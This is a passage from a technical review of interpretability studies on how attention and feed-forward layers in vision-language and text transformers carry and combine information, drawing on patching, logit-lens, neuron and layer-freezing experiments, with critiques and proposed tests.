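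Each test covered a single block and one of seven groups of tokens. Three groups were visual tokens: those before the object, those covering it and those after it. Three were text tokens: those near the boundary with the image, those naming the object and those later in the question. The seventh group was the last token alone.

Attention layers in the middle blocks had a strong effect at the last token. Averaged over 3,000 questions, this token's attention to the object's patches and to its name also rose sharply around block 15. Li and colleagues suggest that the model starts to combine the image and the question at about this depth.

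They describe the feed-forward results as three stages:

1. In early blocks, the layers at the object's visual tokens encode local features that are purely visual.
2. In middle blocks, the layers at the object's name in the question form a representation that increasingly combines text and image.
3. In deeper blocks, the layers at the last token "progressively accumulate a cross-modal and task-relevant representation".

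The recovery rates show where restoring a feed-forward output helps. The descriptions of what those outputs contain are an interpretation, because one can't tell from a single number whether an output holds visual features or a finished answer.

The rates don't show accumulation either. Suppose ten late layers each recover 5% of the lost probability. Each might add new information about the dog, or all ten might repeat the same "Yes" signal. Restoring one block at a time would give the same ten numbers in both cases. Restoring block 16, then blocks 16 and 17 together, and so on would show whether the effects add up, but they could add up even if every layer repeated the same signal.

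Another weakness is that every object in the test was in its photograph, so "Yes" was always the right answer. Because noise obscures the whole picture, a layer that only signalled that the picture was clear might make "Yes" more likely for any object. Questions about absent objects would identify such a layer, but they couldn't show whether a late feed-forward layer created its content or only repeated what attention had delivered around block 15.

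### Injecting middle-layer outputs into later layers

Li and colleagues also used their recovery rates to reduce hallucination, which here means reporting objects that aren't in the picture. Their method, Intermediate Representation Injection (IRI), adds the last token's outputs from a few influential layers to the outputs of later layers while the model runs. For a feed-forward layer l, the new output is

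m̃ₗ = mₗ + λ Σₖ Rₖ mₖ, summed over the source layers k before l

where mₖ is the output of source layer k, Rₖ is its recovery rate and λ sets the strength. The method then rescales the result to the length of the original output, so the injection changes the output's direction but not its size. It treats attention outputs in the same way. For each kind of layer, the researchers used three sources and ten targets.

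IRI improved accuracy on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures. Its hardest version asks about absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture. On that version, IRI raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 78.96% to 85.17%. Two newer models started higher and gained less on POPE: Qwen2-VL-7B went from 88.49% to 89.04%, and InternVL2-8B from 86.67% to 87.69%.

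IRI raised the share of present objects that LLaVA recognised on POPE from about 73% to 79%, and lowered the share of absent objects that it wrongly reported from about 15% to 9%. Because half of POPE's questions have the answer "Yes", both shares can be calculated from the accuracy and the F1 score, which combines how often "Yes" answers are right with how many present objects the model finds. If IRI had only made LLaVA favour "Yes", both shares would have risen. The injected outputs evidently carry information about the particular picture, which the tracing experiment could not establish because it scored only "Yes".

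Whether the feed-forward layers created that information is a separate matter. The researchers ran several reduced versions of the method on the same questions:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No injection | 78.96% |
| Full method | 85.17% |
| Attention outputs only | 84.93% |
| Feed-forward outputs only | 85.07% |
| Recovery rates left out of the formula | 84.42% |
| Sources and targets in the first ten blocks | 78.46% |
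| Sources and targets in the last ten blocks | 80.42% |

The full method gained 6.21 points, while injecting only attention outputs gained 5.97 and injecting only feed-forward outputs gained 6.11. Since either kind alone gives almost the full gain, the two seem to carry much the same useful information. This would happen if the feed-forward layers repeated what attention brought, or if they turned it into something new that later layers could work out equally well from the attention outputs.

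Limiting the method to the last ten blocks left less than a quarter of the gain. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that deep layers are already mainly producing the output, which is in tension with their claim that these layers keep accumulating content. However, the test was somewhat biased against the deep layers, because content injected there has fewer blocks through which to affect the answer.

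### Editing one part of the picture

In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) avoided noise by changing only the part of a picture that the question is about. For a question about the colour of a shirt, GPT-4o rewrote the question with a different colour, a segmentation tool found the shirt, and an image editor recoloured it. The researchers checked the edits by hand and discarded about 10%.

On questions about colour, the edited pictures' features in LLaVA's image encoder stayed close to those of the originals, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. The similarity was 0.88 with the weakest Gaussian noise tried and 0.34 with the strongest.

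They sampled 12,647 yes-or-no questions about attributes, objects and relations, split about equally between the two answers. For the patching experiments, they used cases where the model answered correctly for the original picture and wrongly for the edited one. This design deals with two problems in the noise experiment. A layer that only signals that the picture is clear should score close to zero, because both pictures are clear, and a general bias towards "Yes" can't help with all the questions.

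At the last token of LLaVA-1.5-7B, restoring attention helped most in block 16, and restoring a feed-forward layer helped most in block 18. In InstructBLIP, an older model that connects the image to its language model differently, the corresponding blocks were 13 and 23. Wang and colleagues conclude that attention retrieves the relevant content at middle depth and that feed-forward layers have more influence on the final decision.

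The order of the peaks fits both the common account and amplification, since attention has to deliver information before a feed-forward layer can work on it or strengthen it. In LLaVA, the feed-forward peak comes only two blocks after the attention peak, with more than a dozen blocks still to come. A single peak at that depth is weak evidence for a build-up through the rest of the network.

The researchers measured how much each restoration raised the logit of the correct answer, without subtracting the change in the logit of the wrong one. A layer that raised "Yes" and "No" equally would do well on this measure without affecting the choice between them. The last feed-forward layer of Llama-3-8B did something similar on addition problems, where it raised the scores of many numbers at once.

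Wang and colleagues also improved both models by rescaling selected attention heads. LLaVA's average accuracy on their questions rose from 84.72% to 89.48%, although they didn't directly change any feed-forward layer. As with IRI, strengthening a component can improve the answers whether it created the useful content or only passed it on.

### Cues from attention, answers from feed-forward layers

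Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to each layer in a few examples to see what the outputs contained. For a question about whether a woman was holding skis, the important attention layers gave words such as "hold", "woman" and "ski", while the feed-forward layers gave "yes" or "no". Wang and colleagues don't report how often this pattern occurs across their questions. If it were general, it would be good support for the idea that attention supplies cues and feed-forward layers turn them into an answer.

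Their further examples complicate this account. For questions such as whether a chair is made of wood, "yes" began to appear in the attention outputs around block 9, but feed-forward outputs gave answer words consistently only after block 15. Many of the cues, such as "wood", "material" and "color", appeared in the attention outputs only later, from block 16 to block 25.

The early "yes" may not be an answer to the question. The prompts ended with an instruction to answer using "Yes" or "No", so attention may have copied the word from there. The instruction also weakens the evidence from the feed-forward outputs, because a layer could promote both permitted answers without comparing the picture with the question. The gap between the scores of "yes" and "no", measured across many pictures, would be more informative than the top word.

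An answer that can be read from a model's layers may also have no effect on its output. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) examines POPE questions that three vision-language models get wrong even though the right answer can be read from their middle layers. Patching those layers had too little effect for the researchers to treat the readable answer as a cause of the output. They found one attention head in InternVL3 with a causal effect, but its output wasn't the readable answer. The result applies to patching whole vectors and single heads, and they note that a finer method might still find a causal route.

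### Why factual questions point to early layers

Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, located the important feed-forward layers early in the network. They used questions that require a fact about something in a picture, such as which city a building is in. They damaged the prompt by changing the words that refer to the pictured object, and left the picture unchanged. With a photograph of the Space Needle, for example, they replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal", which made the original answer, "Seattle", less likely.

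In LLaVA-7B, restoring feed-forward layers in blocks 1–4 at these words brought back much of the lost probability. When a text-only model with the same language backbone answered text versions of the questions, the corresponding layers were in blocks 4–7. Early attention layers also had large effects in LLaVA. Basu and colleagues concluded that vision-language models retrieve facts from earlier layers than language models do.

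This result differs from Li and colleagues' partly because the two teams damaged different inputs, and patching measures only the effect of restoring information that differs between the runs. The factual experiment changed the words but kept the picture, so a layer could score highly by restoring the meaning of "this building", which the model needs no matter where it looks up the city. The noise experiment changed the picture alone, so only layers that carried information from it could score.

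The layers in blocks 1–4 probably don't look up the city. The lookup depends on which building is in the picture, and according to the transfer ledger, almost no image information reaches LLaVA-1.5-7B's text tokens that early. The ledger comes from other kinds of question, so factual questions could be an exception. A simpler explanation is that the early layers identify "this building" as a reference to the picture, and the lookup happens later.

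Basu and colleagues supported their account by editing the weights of early feed-forward layers. On about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered incorrectly, the average probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and to 0.76 when the questions were reworded. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. Editing early layers worked better than editing middle or late ones. But Hase and colleagues found that in GPT-J, how well an edit to a layer works hardly depends on whether patching locates the fact there.

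The questions that came closest to combining image and text had two requirements. To name a film that "this director" made in 2006, for example, a model has to take the director from the picture and the year from the text. For information about the year, Basu and colleagues found effects in both early and middle layers, but only when they restored at least six layers at once. These questions test for cross-modal content better than asking whether a dog is present, and the results showed no sign that the late layers were especially important.

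The findings about attention are more consistent. Basu and colleagues found that the last token's reliance on the words referring to the picture peaked in blocks 16 and 17. Wang and colleagues found a peak in block 16, and the noise study showed a sharp rise around block 15. The three teams got similar results with different questions and different kinds of damage, so attention probably brings much of the relevant content to the last token in the middle of LLaVA.

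### Visual tokens that decode into words

Feed-forward layers also process the visual tokens, whose vectors become more like words in later blocks. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) first tested where LLaVA-1.5-7B keeps information about an object. They replaced the visual tokens covering the object and its immediate surroundings, 33 on average, with an average visual token. The model then failed on 51% of the objects whose presence it had confirmed, and on 87% of the open questions it had answered correctly, such as "What is on the bed?". Replacing 40 random visual tokens changed none of these answers.

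They then applied the logit lens to the visual tokens' vectors. In the best layer for each image, an average of 23.7% of the tokens covering an object had the object's name as their top word. The best layer was the 26th of 33 on average, counting the input as a layer. Some tokens decoded to details instead, such as "diam" for the diamond pattern on a sweater. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the share was only 6.5%, but the best layers were again late. These figures may understate how much visual tokens have in common with text, because the logit lens detects only single words. *LatentLens* (2026) matches visual tokens with longer pieces of text and describes the tokens as highly interpretable.

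*Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out that what these vectors decode to depends on the image alone, because visual tokens can't attend to the question. The vectors therefore aren't cross-modal, however word-like they become.

The visual tokens could still supply the last token with image information for late layers to combine with text. When Neo and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the object's patches and their neighbours in blocks 15–24, LLaVA kept 82% of its correct answers to 100 open questions. It kept 89% when they blocked the same route in blocks 21–31, and 67% when they blocked it in every block. So for some object-naming questions, image information still reaches the last token in the later blocks. This is consistent with Salazar and colleagues' finding of a direct route for naming objects in Qwen3-VL-4B.

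In the factual study, Basu and colleagues saw that the words referring to the picture attended mainly to the last 36 or so visual tokens, and proposed that these tokens might summarise the image. Neo and colleagues tested this by blocking the flow of information from all other visual tokens into the last row of the image, and accuracy didn't change. Recognising objects therefore doesn't require a summary in that row, though one may matter for factual questions.

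Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, studied how close image and text vectors are to each other at three depths in each of two models. At each depth, they sorted vectors from the residual stream into 8,192 groups of near neighbours. They called a group mixed if visual and text tokens each made up less than 80% of it.

| Model | Mixed groups at the three depths |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (layers 8, 16 and 29) | 0, 55, 472 |
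| Qwen3-VL-8B (layers 9, 18 and 27) | 464, 61, 128 |

LLaVA's results fit a pattern in which image and text content gradually move closer together across layers, although mixed groups made up only 5.7% of the total even at layer 29. Qwen3-VL's results don't fit this pattern. It had the most mixed groups at the earliest depth, perhaps because it adds image features to the visual tokens in its first few blocks.

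A mixed group contains vectors from both visual and text tokens, but no single vector in it need combine the two. The method also doesn't separate the contributions of attention and feed-forward layers. Kachko and colleagues could steer the models' output by moving vectors towards the centre of a group, which shows that the groups capture something the models use, but not that a late feed-forward layer compared the picture with the question.

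### Neurons that respond to both image and text

Some researchers have looked for combined image and text content in individual neurons. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) classifies neurons as visual, text or multimodal. The multimodal neurons respond strongly to both visual and text tokens for the same concept, such as a picture of a dog and the word "dog".

Responding to either signal isn't the same as combining them. Suppose two neurons receive a signal of 1 if the question mentions a dog and another signal of 1 if the picture shows one. Both neurons add the signals and use ReLU, but they have different biases:

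| Dog in question | Dog in picture | Activation with bias 0 | Activation with bias −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 2 | 0.5 |

A study of multimodal neurons would pick out the neuron with bias 0, because it responds to the word and the picture each on its own. That neuron only adds the two signals, since its four-way remainder is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The neuron with bias −1.5 has a remainder of 0.5 and detects the match, but it would look inactive if researchers showed it the word and the picture separately. The usual way of finding multimodal neurons can therefore miss the ones that matter most for this question.

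Neurons in a language model can respond to images even if the model was trained only on text. According to *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025), Schwettmann and colleagues (2023) connected an image encoder to a frozen text-only transformer through a single linear layer. They found neurons in the deeper layers that turn visual information into related words and causally affect the model's captions. These neurons presumably respond to image features that resemble features they already responded to in text. They may turn image content into words without combining it with anything in the prompt.

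The best neuron-level support for a late build-up comes from Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 blocks. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) replaced each of its feed-forward layers with a transcoder, a wider layer trained to give nearly the same output with only 48 active units. They found that units representing visual and semantic content together appeared only from about block 20 onwards. Most units in earlier blocks represented one or the other.

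The researchers gave the model a picture of Mars and the text "This is the planet", but suppressed the units for the appearance of Mars and activated the ones for Earth. The model's later units and output switched to concepts related to Earth. With a picture of the sum 1 + 2, they found units in the middle layers for the shape of the numeral "3", which wasn't in the picture. The layers thus seem to hold new content as well as what the image encoder supplied, although the new content in this case was visual.

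Yang and colleagues studied a single model and relied on experts to label and group the units by hand. They acknowledge that, for tasks such as arithmetic, they can't easily tell units that take part in the computation from units that represent its result. A unit in block 22 that responds to both a picture and a concept may have combined them, or it may respond to a combination that an earlier layer produced.

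*Where Does Vision Meet Language?* (2026) seems to place the fusion of image and text content before the late layers. In seven vision-language models, masking the visual tokens beyond layers 18–20 made little difference to accuracy, and the researchers concluded that fusion was largely complete by then. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* likewise places it mainly in the intermediate layers. Both conclusions rest on when the text tokens stop depending on the visual tokens. By that point, the text tokens might hold information about the image and the question that is not yet combined, so late feed-forward layers could still combine it.

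### What vision-language models share with language models

If the text tokens already contain what they need from the image, late layers may process it using computations that the model learned from text. In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a text-only math model. They recorded which neurons mattered when the text model solved written problems and when the vision-language model solved geometry problems with diagrams. Of the 6,312 neurons that mattered in at least one model, 4,703 (74.5%) mattered in both.

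These results are less informative about feed-forward layers than the word "neuron" suggests, because Cui and colleagues count any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention layers. Most of the shared neurons were in the matrices that compute attention keys, with fewer in those that compute attention values. The shared neurons clustered in blocks before 6 and after 20. Some were in feed-forward layers, including one in block 14 that made the text model produce more words and symbols from algebra when amplified. The two models also belong to the same family, so some overlap is unsurprising.

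Setting the shared neurons to zero reduced the accuracy of three vision-language models to 0.0 on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images. Removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers did less damage. The shared neurons are clearly important, but MathVista includes multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would earn some points, so a score of zero suggests that the models could no longer produce usable answers. It therefore isn't good evidence that these neurons specialise in reasoning, let alone in combining image and text.

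### How to tell carrying from combining

None of these experiments tests whether a late feed-forward layer can combine image and question when earlier layers have not. Researchers could test this by extending the four-way comparison. They would use a photograph of a dog on a beach (I) and one of the same beach without the dog (I′). They would ask two questions of the same length, one about a dog (Q) and one about an umbrella (Q′). The answer is "Yes" only for I with Q.

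They would save the last token's vector h′ just before the feed-forward layer in all four runs. From the three runs with the answer "No", they could then construct the input that the layer would receive for I and Q if the model had merely added the information from the image and the question:

h_add = h′(I, Q′) + h′(I′, Q) − h′(I′, Q′)

Suppose the vector contains three signals, one for a dog in the question, one for a dog in the picture, and one that an earlier layer adds when it finds a match:

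| Signal | I, Q′ | I′, Q | I′, Q′ | h_add | Real input for I, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in the question | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog in the picture | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Match already found | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The constructed input contains both of the separate signals but not the match. Researchers would give it to the feed-forward layer and insert the output into the run with the dog photograph and the dog question, leaving the residual stream around the layer unchanged. If the output still favours "Yes" over "No" as strongly as before, the layer can combine the two signals itself. If the output no longer favours "Yes", the layer was relying on a match that attention or an earlier feed-forward layer had already computed.

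To test for a build-up, researchers would repeat this experiment for every late block, then for several blocks together. If Li and colleagues' interpretation is right, many late feed-forward layers should still contribute to the right answer when they receive only the separate signals. Almost none should if the layers only carry or amplify a finished result.

The constructed vector may not resemble any that the model produces on real prompts, so a layer could fail for that reason alone. The copying test that located addition in block 18 of Llama-3.1-8B would use vectors closer to real ones. Researchers would find the part of the last token's vector that represents the object in the picture, then replace it with the corresponding part from another photograph, once just before the feed-forward layer and once just after. If the layer compares the picture with the question, replacing this part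 before the layer should change the answer, while replacing it afterward should have much less effect. Copying the part that represents "present" or "absent" should have much less effect before the layer than after it.

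## Do the two kinds of layer keep to separate roles across models?

The studies of recall, arithmetic and images each tested one kind of task, usually in a few models. Researchers can also measure how each layer changes the vectors of all the tokens at once, regardless of the task. If attention mostly rearranges information and feed-forward layers mostly add to it, the two kinds of layer should change those vectors differently in every model.

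### Two measures of what a layer changes

Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, applied this approach to 15 vision-language models from the Qwen, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT families. They put the vectors of all S tokens into a matrix X, with one row of H numbers per token, and compared X with X′, the same matrix after a layer had added its output.

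Their first measure, representation information discrepancy (RID), shows how far the update leaves the directions already in use:

RID = |erank(X′) − erank(X)| / min(S, H) + (‖(I − P)X′‖ + ‖X′(I − Q)‖) / (2‖X′‖)

Q projects onto the directions that the old vectors use, so X′(I − Q) is the part of the new vectors that lies outside all of them. P does the same for patterns across tokens, and ‖·‖ is the length of a matrix treated as one long list of numbers. The effective rank, erank, is roughly the number of directions that carry substantial weight:

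erank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is direction i's share of the total. Four equally strong directions give 4. If one of them has 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the effective rank is only 1.2.

The second measure, mixing information gain (MixIG), concerns the similarity between tokens. For each token t, Xi and colleagues turn its cosine similarity to every token j into a share:

Pₜⱼ = (1 + cos(t, j)) / Σₖ (1 + cos(t, k))

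They calculate the entropy of these shares, −Σⱼ Pₜⱼ log Pₜⱼ, and average it over all tokens. The entropy is highest when a token is equally similar to all the others. MixIG is the increase in this average after the update.

| Update | RID | MixIG |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Feed-forward | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Attention with random weights | 0.44 | −0.50 |
| Random noise in place of attention's output | 0.61 | −0.80 |

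Just switching the models' position encoding on or off gives a RID of 0.062, so by this measure attention adds almost nothing new. Xi and colleagues conclude that attention reconfigures existing information while feed-forward layers expand the set of directions in use, and they found this separation in all 15 models.

Part of the MixIG contrast follows from the architecture. Attention adds weighted averages over tokens, which tends to make tokens more alike, while a feed-forward layer processes each token separately. But attention with random weights lowered the entropy, so training must also contribute.

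The size of the MixIG scores is hard to interpret. The average entropy of any set of vectors is within log 2 (about 0.69) of its maximum, so it can't rise by 0.61 in block after block. The 0.61 must be a total over the blocks or a rescaled value, and only the contrast between the layers is informative.

### Is a new direction a new meaning?

Random noise has the highest RID, so a high score alone can't show that a layer added anything meaningful. A layer that added the same fixed vector to every token would also score above zero if that vector pointed in an unused direction, even though the vector would carry no information about the prompt.

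The measure can also miss new content. For example, if the prompt ends with an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No", the direction for "Yes" is already present at that word's position. A late feed-forward layer that compares the question with the picture and adds "Yes" at the last token may then determine the answer without adding a new direction to the matrix.

Feed-forward layers could score higher than attention partly by making larger updates, because RID divides by the length of X′ and not by the length of the update. Suppose two tokens have the vectors (3, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), and a layer adds 12 to the third number of the second vector. The length of X′ is then 13, and the new direction contributes 12 / (2 × 13) = 0.46 to the score. If the layer had added 1 instead of 12, the same direction would have contributed only 0.10.

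In the noise test, Xi and colleagues matched the noise to the statistics of attention's real output, and the noise scored ten times as high as attention did. Attention's low score must therefore come largely from the direction of its output, not just its size. A fair comparison of the two kinds of layer would take the part of each layer's update that lies outside the old directions and divide it by the length of that update.

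The results are good evidence of a consistent geometric difference between attention and feed-forward layers. They are much weaker evidence that feed-forward layers create the content an answer depends on, since neither measure uses the answer.

### Replacing attention scores with noise

Xi and colleagues also tested whether attention has to pick out the right tokens. In chosen heads and blocks, they substituted random Gaussian noise for the scores that determine how much each token attends to the others. They drew one noise pattern per input and used it in all the chosen heads and blocks. They left the rest of each head unchanged, including the matrices that turn the attended vectors into its output, and still prevented tokens from attending to later positions.

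The table shows accuracy on POPE and VMC-Bench before and after the change. VMC-Bench combines 20 sets of multiple-choice questions about images. Blocks are numbered from 0.

| Model | Blocks with noise | Share of heads | POPE | VMC-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1–27 | 30% | 86.5% → 87.5% | 74.3% → 74.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18–23 | 60% | 74.4% → 75.0% | 48.7% → 50.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 21–27 | 30% | 86.2% → 87.3% | 66.8% → 67.8% |

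Across four models and seven benchmarks, the noise lowered scores by at most about half a percentage point and often raised them slightly. The small gains may partly reflect selection, because the researchers chose the heads and blocks after comparing several options on VMC-Bench.

At first sight, this is awkward for an account in which feed-forward layers work on what attention has gathered. If random attention does just as well, those layers don't seem to need carefully chosen inputs. But the result depends heavily on where the noise goes. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Xi and colleagues tried several ranges of six blocks:

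| Blocks with noise | VMC-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 48.7% |
| 2–7 | 36.3% |
| 6–11 | 40.3% |
| 12–17 | 46.9% |
| 18–23 | 50.7% |
| 24–29 | 49.0% |

This fits the transfer ledger, in which the image transfer in this model ends just before block 14. Noise does little harm after that point because the text tokens already hold the necessary image information, and later feed-forward layers can still process it. The loss from noise in blocks 2–7 is harder to attribute to the image, because the noise also disrupts attention between the question's words.

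In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the noise covered every block but the first, so timing can't explain why it was harmless. However, 70% of the heads in each block kept their learned scores and could presumably compensate for the others. With noise in all the heads of those blocks, accuracy on VMC-Bench fell to 71.0%. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, noise in all the heads of the last seven blocks reduced accuracy to 30.1%. In Ocean-R1-7B, a reasoning model built on Qwen, noise in all the heads of blocks 1–27 reduced it to 8.6%, probably because the model had stopped producing usable answers.

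Xi and colleagues take their results as a sign that much of the scoring in visual attention is redundant. That is reasonable for the heads and blocks they chose, but it doesn't follow that feed-forward layers can do without well-aimed attention. That conclusion would require the noise to be harmless in all the heads of the blocks where the image information moves.

The researchers also found some sign that accuracy depends on where attention is directed. On average, 13.1% of strong attention links between image patches involved the object in the question in 100 correctly answered cases, compared with 4.2% in 100 wrong ones. Object size could also explain this difference, because larger objects cover more patches and are easier to recognise.

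### When feed-forward layers compress

Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, seems to find the opposite division. Eliasof used token covariance maps, which show how the vectors of a prompt's tokens vary together:

C = X̃X̃ᵀ / H

Here X̃ is the matrix of token vectors with their average subtracted. An entry of C is large and positive when two tokens differ from the average in a similar way. The effective rank of C is higher when the tokens vary in more ways.

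Eliasof calculated these maps for 14 text models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. The effective rank fell to a low point, which Eliasof calls a bottleneck, and rose again in later blocks. For two of the models, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Eliasof then separated the effects of the two kinds of layer at the bottleneck:

| | Xi and colleagues | Eliasof |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 15 vision-language models | Two text models |
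| Depth | All blocks | The bottleneck |
| Quantity | Directions outside the old ones, plus any change in effective rank | Relative rise or fall in effective rank |
| Attention | 0.06 | +0.054 |
| Feed-forward | 0.21 | −0.066 |

Attention raised the effective rank by about 5% on average (95% interval 1–11%), and feed-forward layers lowered it by about 7% (2–13%). These averages are imprecise, but the two effects went in opposite directions for both models on all three benchmarks tested.

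These results don't have to conflict, because an update can add a new direction and still lower the effective rank. Suppose the tokens vary along two directions, with a variance of 1 in each, so the effective rank is 2. A feed-forward layer then adds a third direction with a variance of 18. The three directions now account for 5%, 5% and 90% of the variance, and the effective rank falls to about 1.5 because most of the variation is along the new direction. RID would count both changes as innovation, since it ignores whether the effective rank went up or down.

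A few tokens with very long vectors could also dominate the map in this way. But when Eliasof gave all the token vectors the same length, the low point in the middle of the network remained for 91% of prompts, down from nearly 100%.

Eliasof describes the bottleneck as a mid-layer stage, but in Qwen2.5-7B it comes at around the fourth of 28 blocks. Eliasof also decoded this model's predictions at nine depths and found them most accurate about three quarters of the way up. The compression by feed-forward layers at the bottleneck is therefore little evidence of what they do late in the network, where they are commonly thought to contribute most.

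Xi and colleagues describe feed-forward layers in general as "subspace-expanding", but Eliasof shows that they can concentrate the variation between tokens. Computing both studies' measures in every block of the same model, and noting whether each one rises or falls, would show whether the roles reverse with depth or the measures capture different things.

Eliasof also found that the bottleneck is learned. In Pythia-410M, the effective rank hardly changed with depth before training, and the low point appeared and deepened during training. If the roles of the layers are learned too, they may depend on what the model has to learn.

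### Which layer learns the easy pattern?

After "John gave a book to", "the" is a safe guess based on the last word alone, but "Mary" may be a better one if that name appeared earlier. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, call predicting "the" a distributional association and predicting "Mary" in-context reasoning. They built a small task that needs both.

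Each sequence is 256 characters long and contains a trigger character. The trigger is followed half the time by a target character chosen for that sequence and half the time by a filler character that is the same in every sequence. The sequence ends with the trigger, and the model has to predict the next character. It can find the target only by looking back, but the filler is always a reasonable guess.

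A transformer with two blocks learned to give the filler the correct probability of about one half. Its second attention layer attended only to places where the trigger preceded the target. When Chen and colleagues removed the second feed-forward layer, the model gave the target a probability of about 0.98. That feed-forward layer evidently stored the link from the trigger to the filler, and attention found the target without it.

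The model learned the filler first and the target later. Chen and colleagues analysed a simpler model mathematically and traced the difference to noise in the gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the weights. Intuitively, every sequence links the trigger to the same filler, so the training examples change the feed-forward weights in similar ways. The target varies between sequences, so its signal is less consistent.

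However, the architecture didn't fix these roles. In a version without feed-forward layers, attention's value matrix learned both the filler and the target, storing them in different directions. This fits the earlier evidence that attention weights in language models can hold some facts.

In this task, the second feed-forward layer adds a prediction based on the last token, rather than turning what attention gathered into the answer. This prediction competes with attention's answer. Something similar happened in Pythia-1B with the prompt "Madrid is located in". After the researchers replaced feed-forward weights with a simpler approximation, the probability of "the" fell from 0.50 to 0.03 and that of "Spain" rose from 0.08 to 0.30.

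Chen and colleagues count this factual answer as in-context reasoning because it combines "Madrid" with "located in". But the prompt doesn't contain "Spain", so some part of the model must have stored it. Their results therefore don't show that attention alone produces the answer, and earlier feed-forward layers could have retrieved it.

### Freezing one part during training

Removing a layer from a trained model shows what that layer learned to do, but not whether another layer could have learned to do the same. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* by freezing parts of small transformers at their random starting values and training the rest. An earlier version was titled *Attention Retrieves, MLP Memorizes*.

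One study compared three restricted models with an ordinary one. In the first, the feed-forward weights kept their random initial values. In the second, the query and key matrices kept theirs, though the attention weights still depended on the input. In the third, each token received a mixture of the others, with random weights that were the same for every input.

In the retrieval task, a model received up to 30 pairs of symbols and had to produce the partner of one of them. The memorisation task had about 262,000 random associations, with no rule to learn.

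| Model | Retrieval | Memorisation | Bits stored per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 2.98 |
| Feed-forward weights frozen | 100% | 19% | 1.13 |
| Query and key matrices frozen | 97% | 69% | 2.25 |
| Fixed random mixture | 11% | 67% | 2.18 |

Retrieval hardly suffered when the feed-forward weights were frozen at random values, but memorisation collapsed. Part of the collapse is due to the model having only about half as many parameters to train. It also stored less per trained parameter.

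Attention contributed to memorisation too. Training the query and key matrices raised accuracy from 69% to 100% with only about 9% more trained parameters. Dong and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers do most of the storing and that the two kinds of layer work together.

The 97% for frozen query and key matrices is more surprising. Dong and colleagues show that the model still formed an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to what came next. Training could still change everything that feeds into the random matrices, so the model could learn vectors that those matrices happened to match. Its log-perplexity on Wikipedia text was also fairly close to the ordinary model's, at 3.07 against 2.78, while the fixed mixture scored 3.73.

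The fixed mixture resembles the noise that Xi and colleagues used, since neither depends on what the tokens contain. A model with this mixture and no better-aimed heads scored 11% on retrieval, where it had to find something that could be anywhere in the prompt. Position was enough for adding pairs of ten-digit numbers, and a model with the fixed mixture trained on that task got every test sum right, while the ordinary model got 98.6%. The digits are always in the same places, so the trained parts of the model can learn to work with any fixed mixture that keeps the digits distinguishable.

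*Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes instead that attention in the deeper blocks is mainly responsible for memorisation. It bypassed the attention layers in chosen blocks and left the feed-forward layers in place. But as in the Qwen experiments on factual recall, disabling attention may only prevent the feed-forward layers from receiving the information from earlier words that they need for the lookup.

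Swapping weights is a better way to distinguish storage from delivery. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) describes a test in which a model learns one set of sequences and then another. A hybrid model combines the feed-forward weights from before the switch to the second set with the attention weights from after it. If feed-forward layers store the sequences, the hybrid should recall the first set better than chance, even though its attention weights come from a model that has forgotten that set.

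### A network without attention

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) removed attention altogether. In their task, a model sees three symbols in the pattern ABA or ABB, then two new symbols, and has to give the symbol that completes the same pattern. For example, after "cat dog dog sun tree", the next symbol should be "tree". They drew the symbols afresh for each prompt from a set of up to 10,000, so the model can't solve the task by remembering which symbols go together.

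The network without attention was a stack of four feed-forward blocks that received all the token vectors joined into one long vector. It learned the task but took about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for a transformer.

To test whether the network represented the pattern itself, Li and Webb calculated the average difference between its internal vectors for ABB and ABA prompts. They added this difference to the network's vectors as it processed new ABA prompts. In all five training runs, the network switched to the ABB answer every time. The prompts used new symbols, so the added vector couldn't have contained the answer.

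The network also passed a similar test on a task that needs information from two places. After "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", it has to answer "tall".

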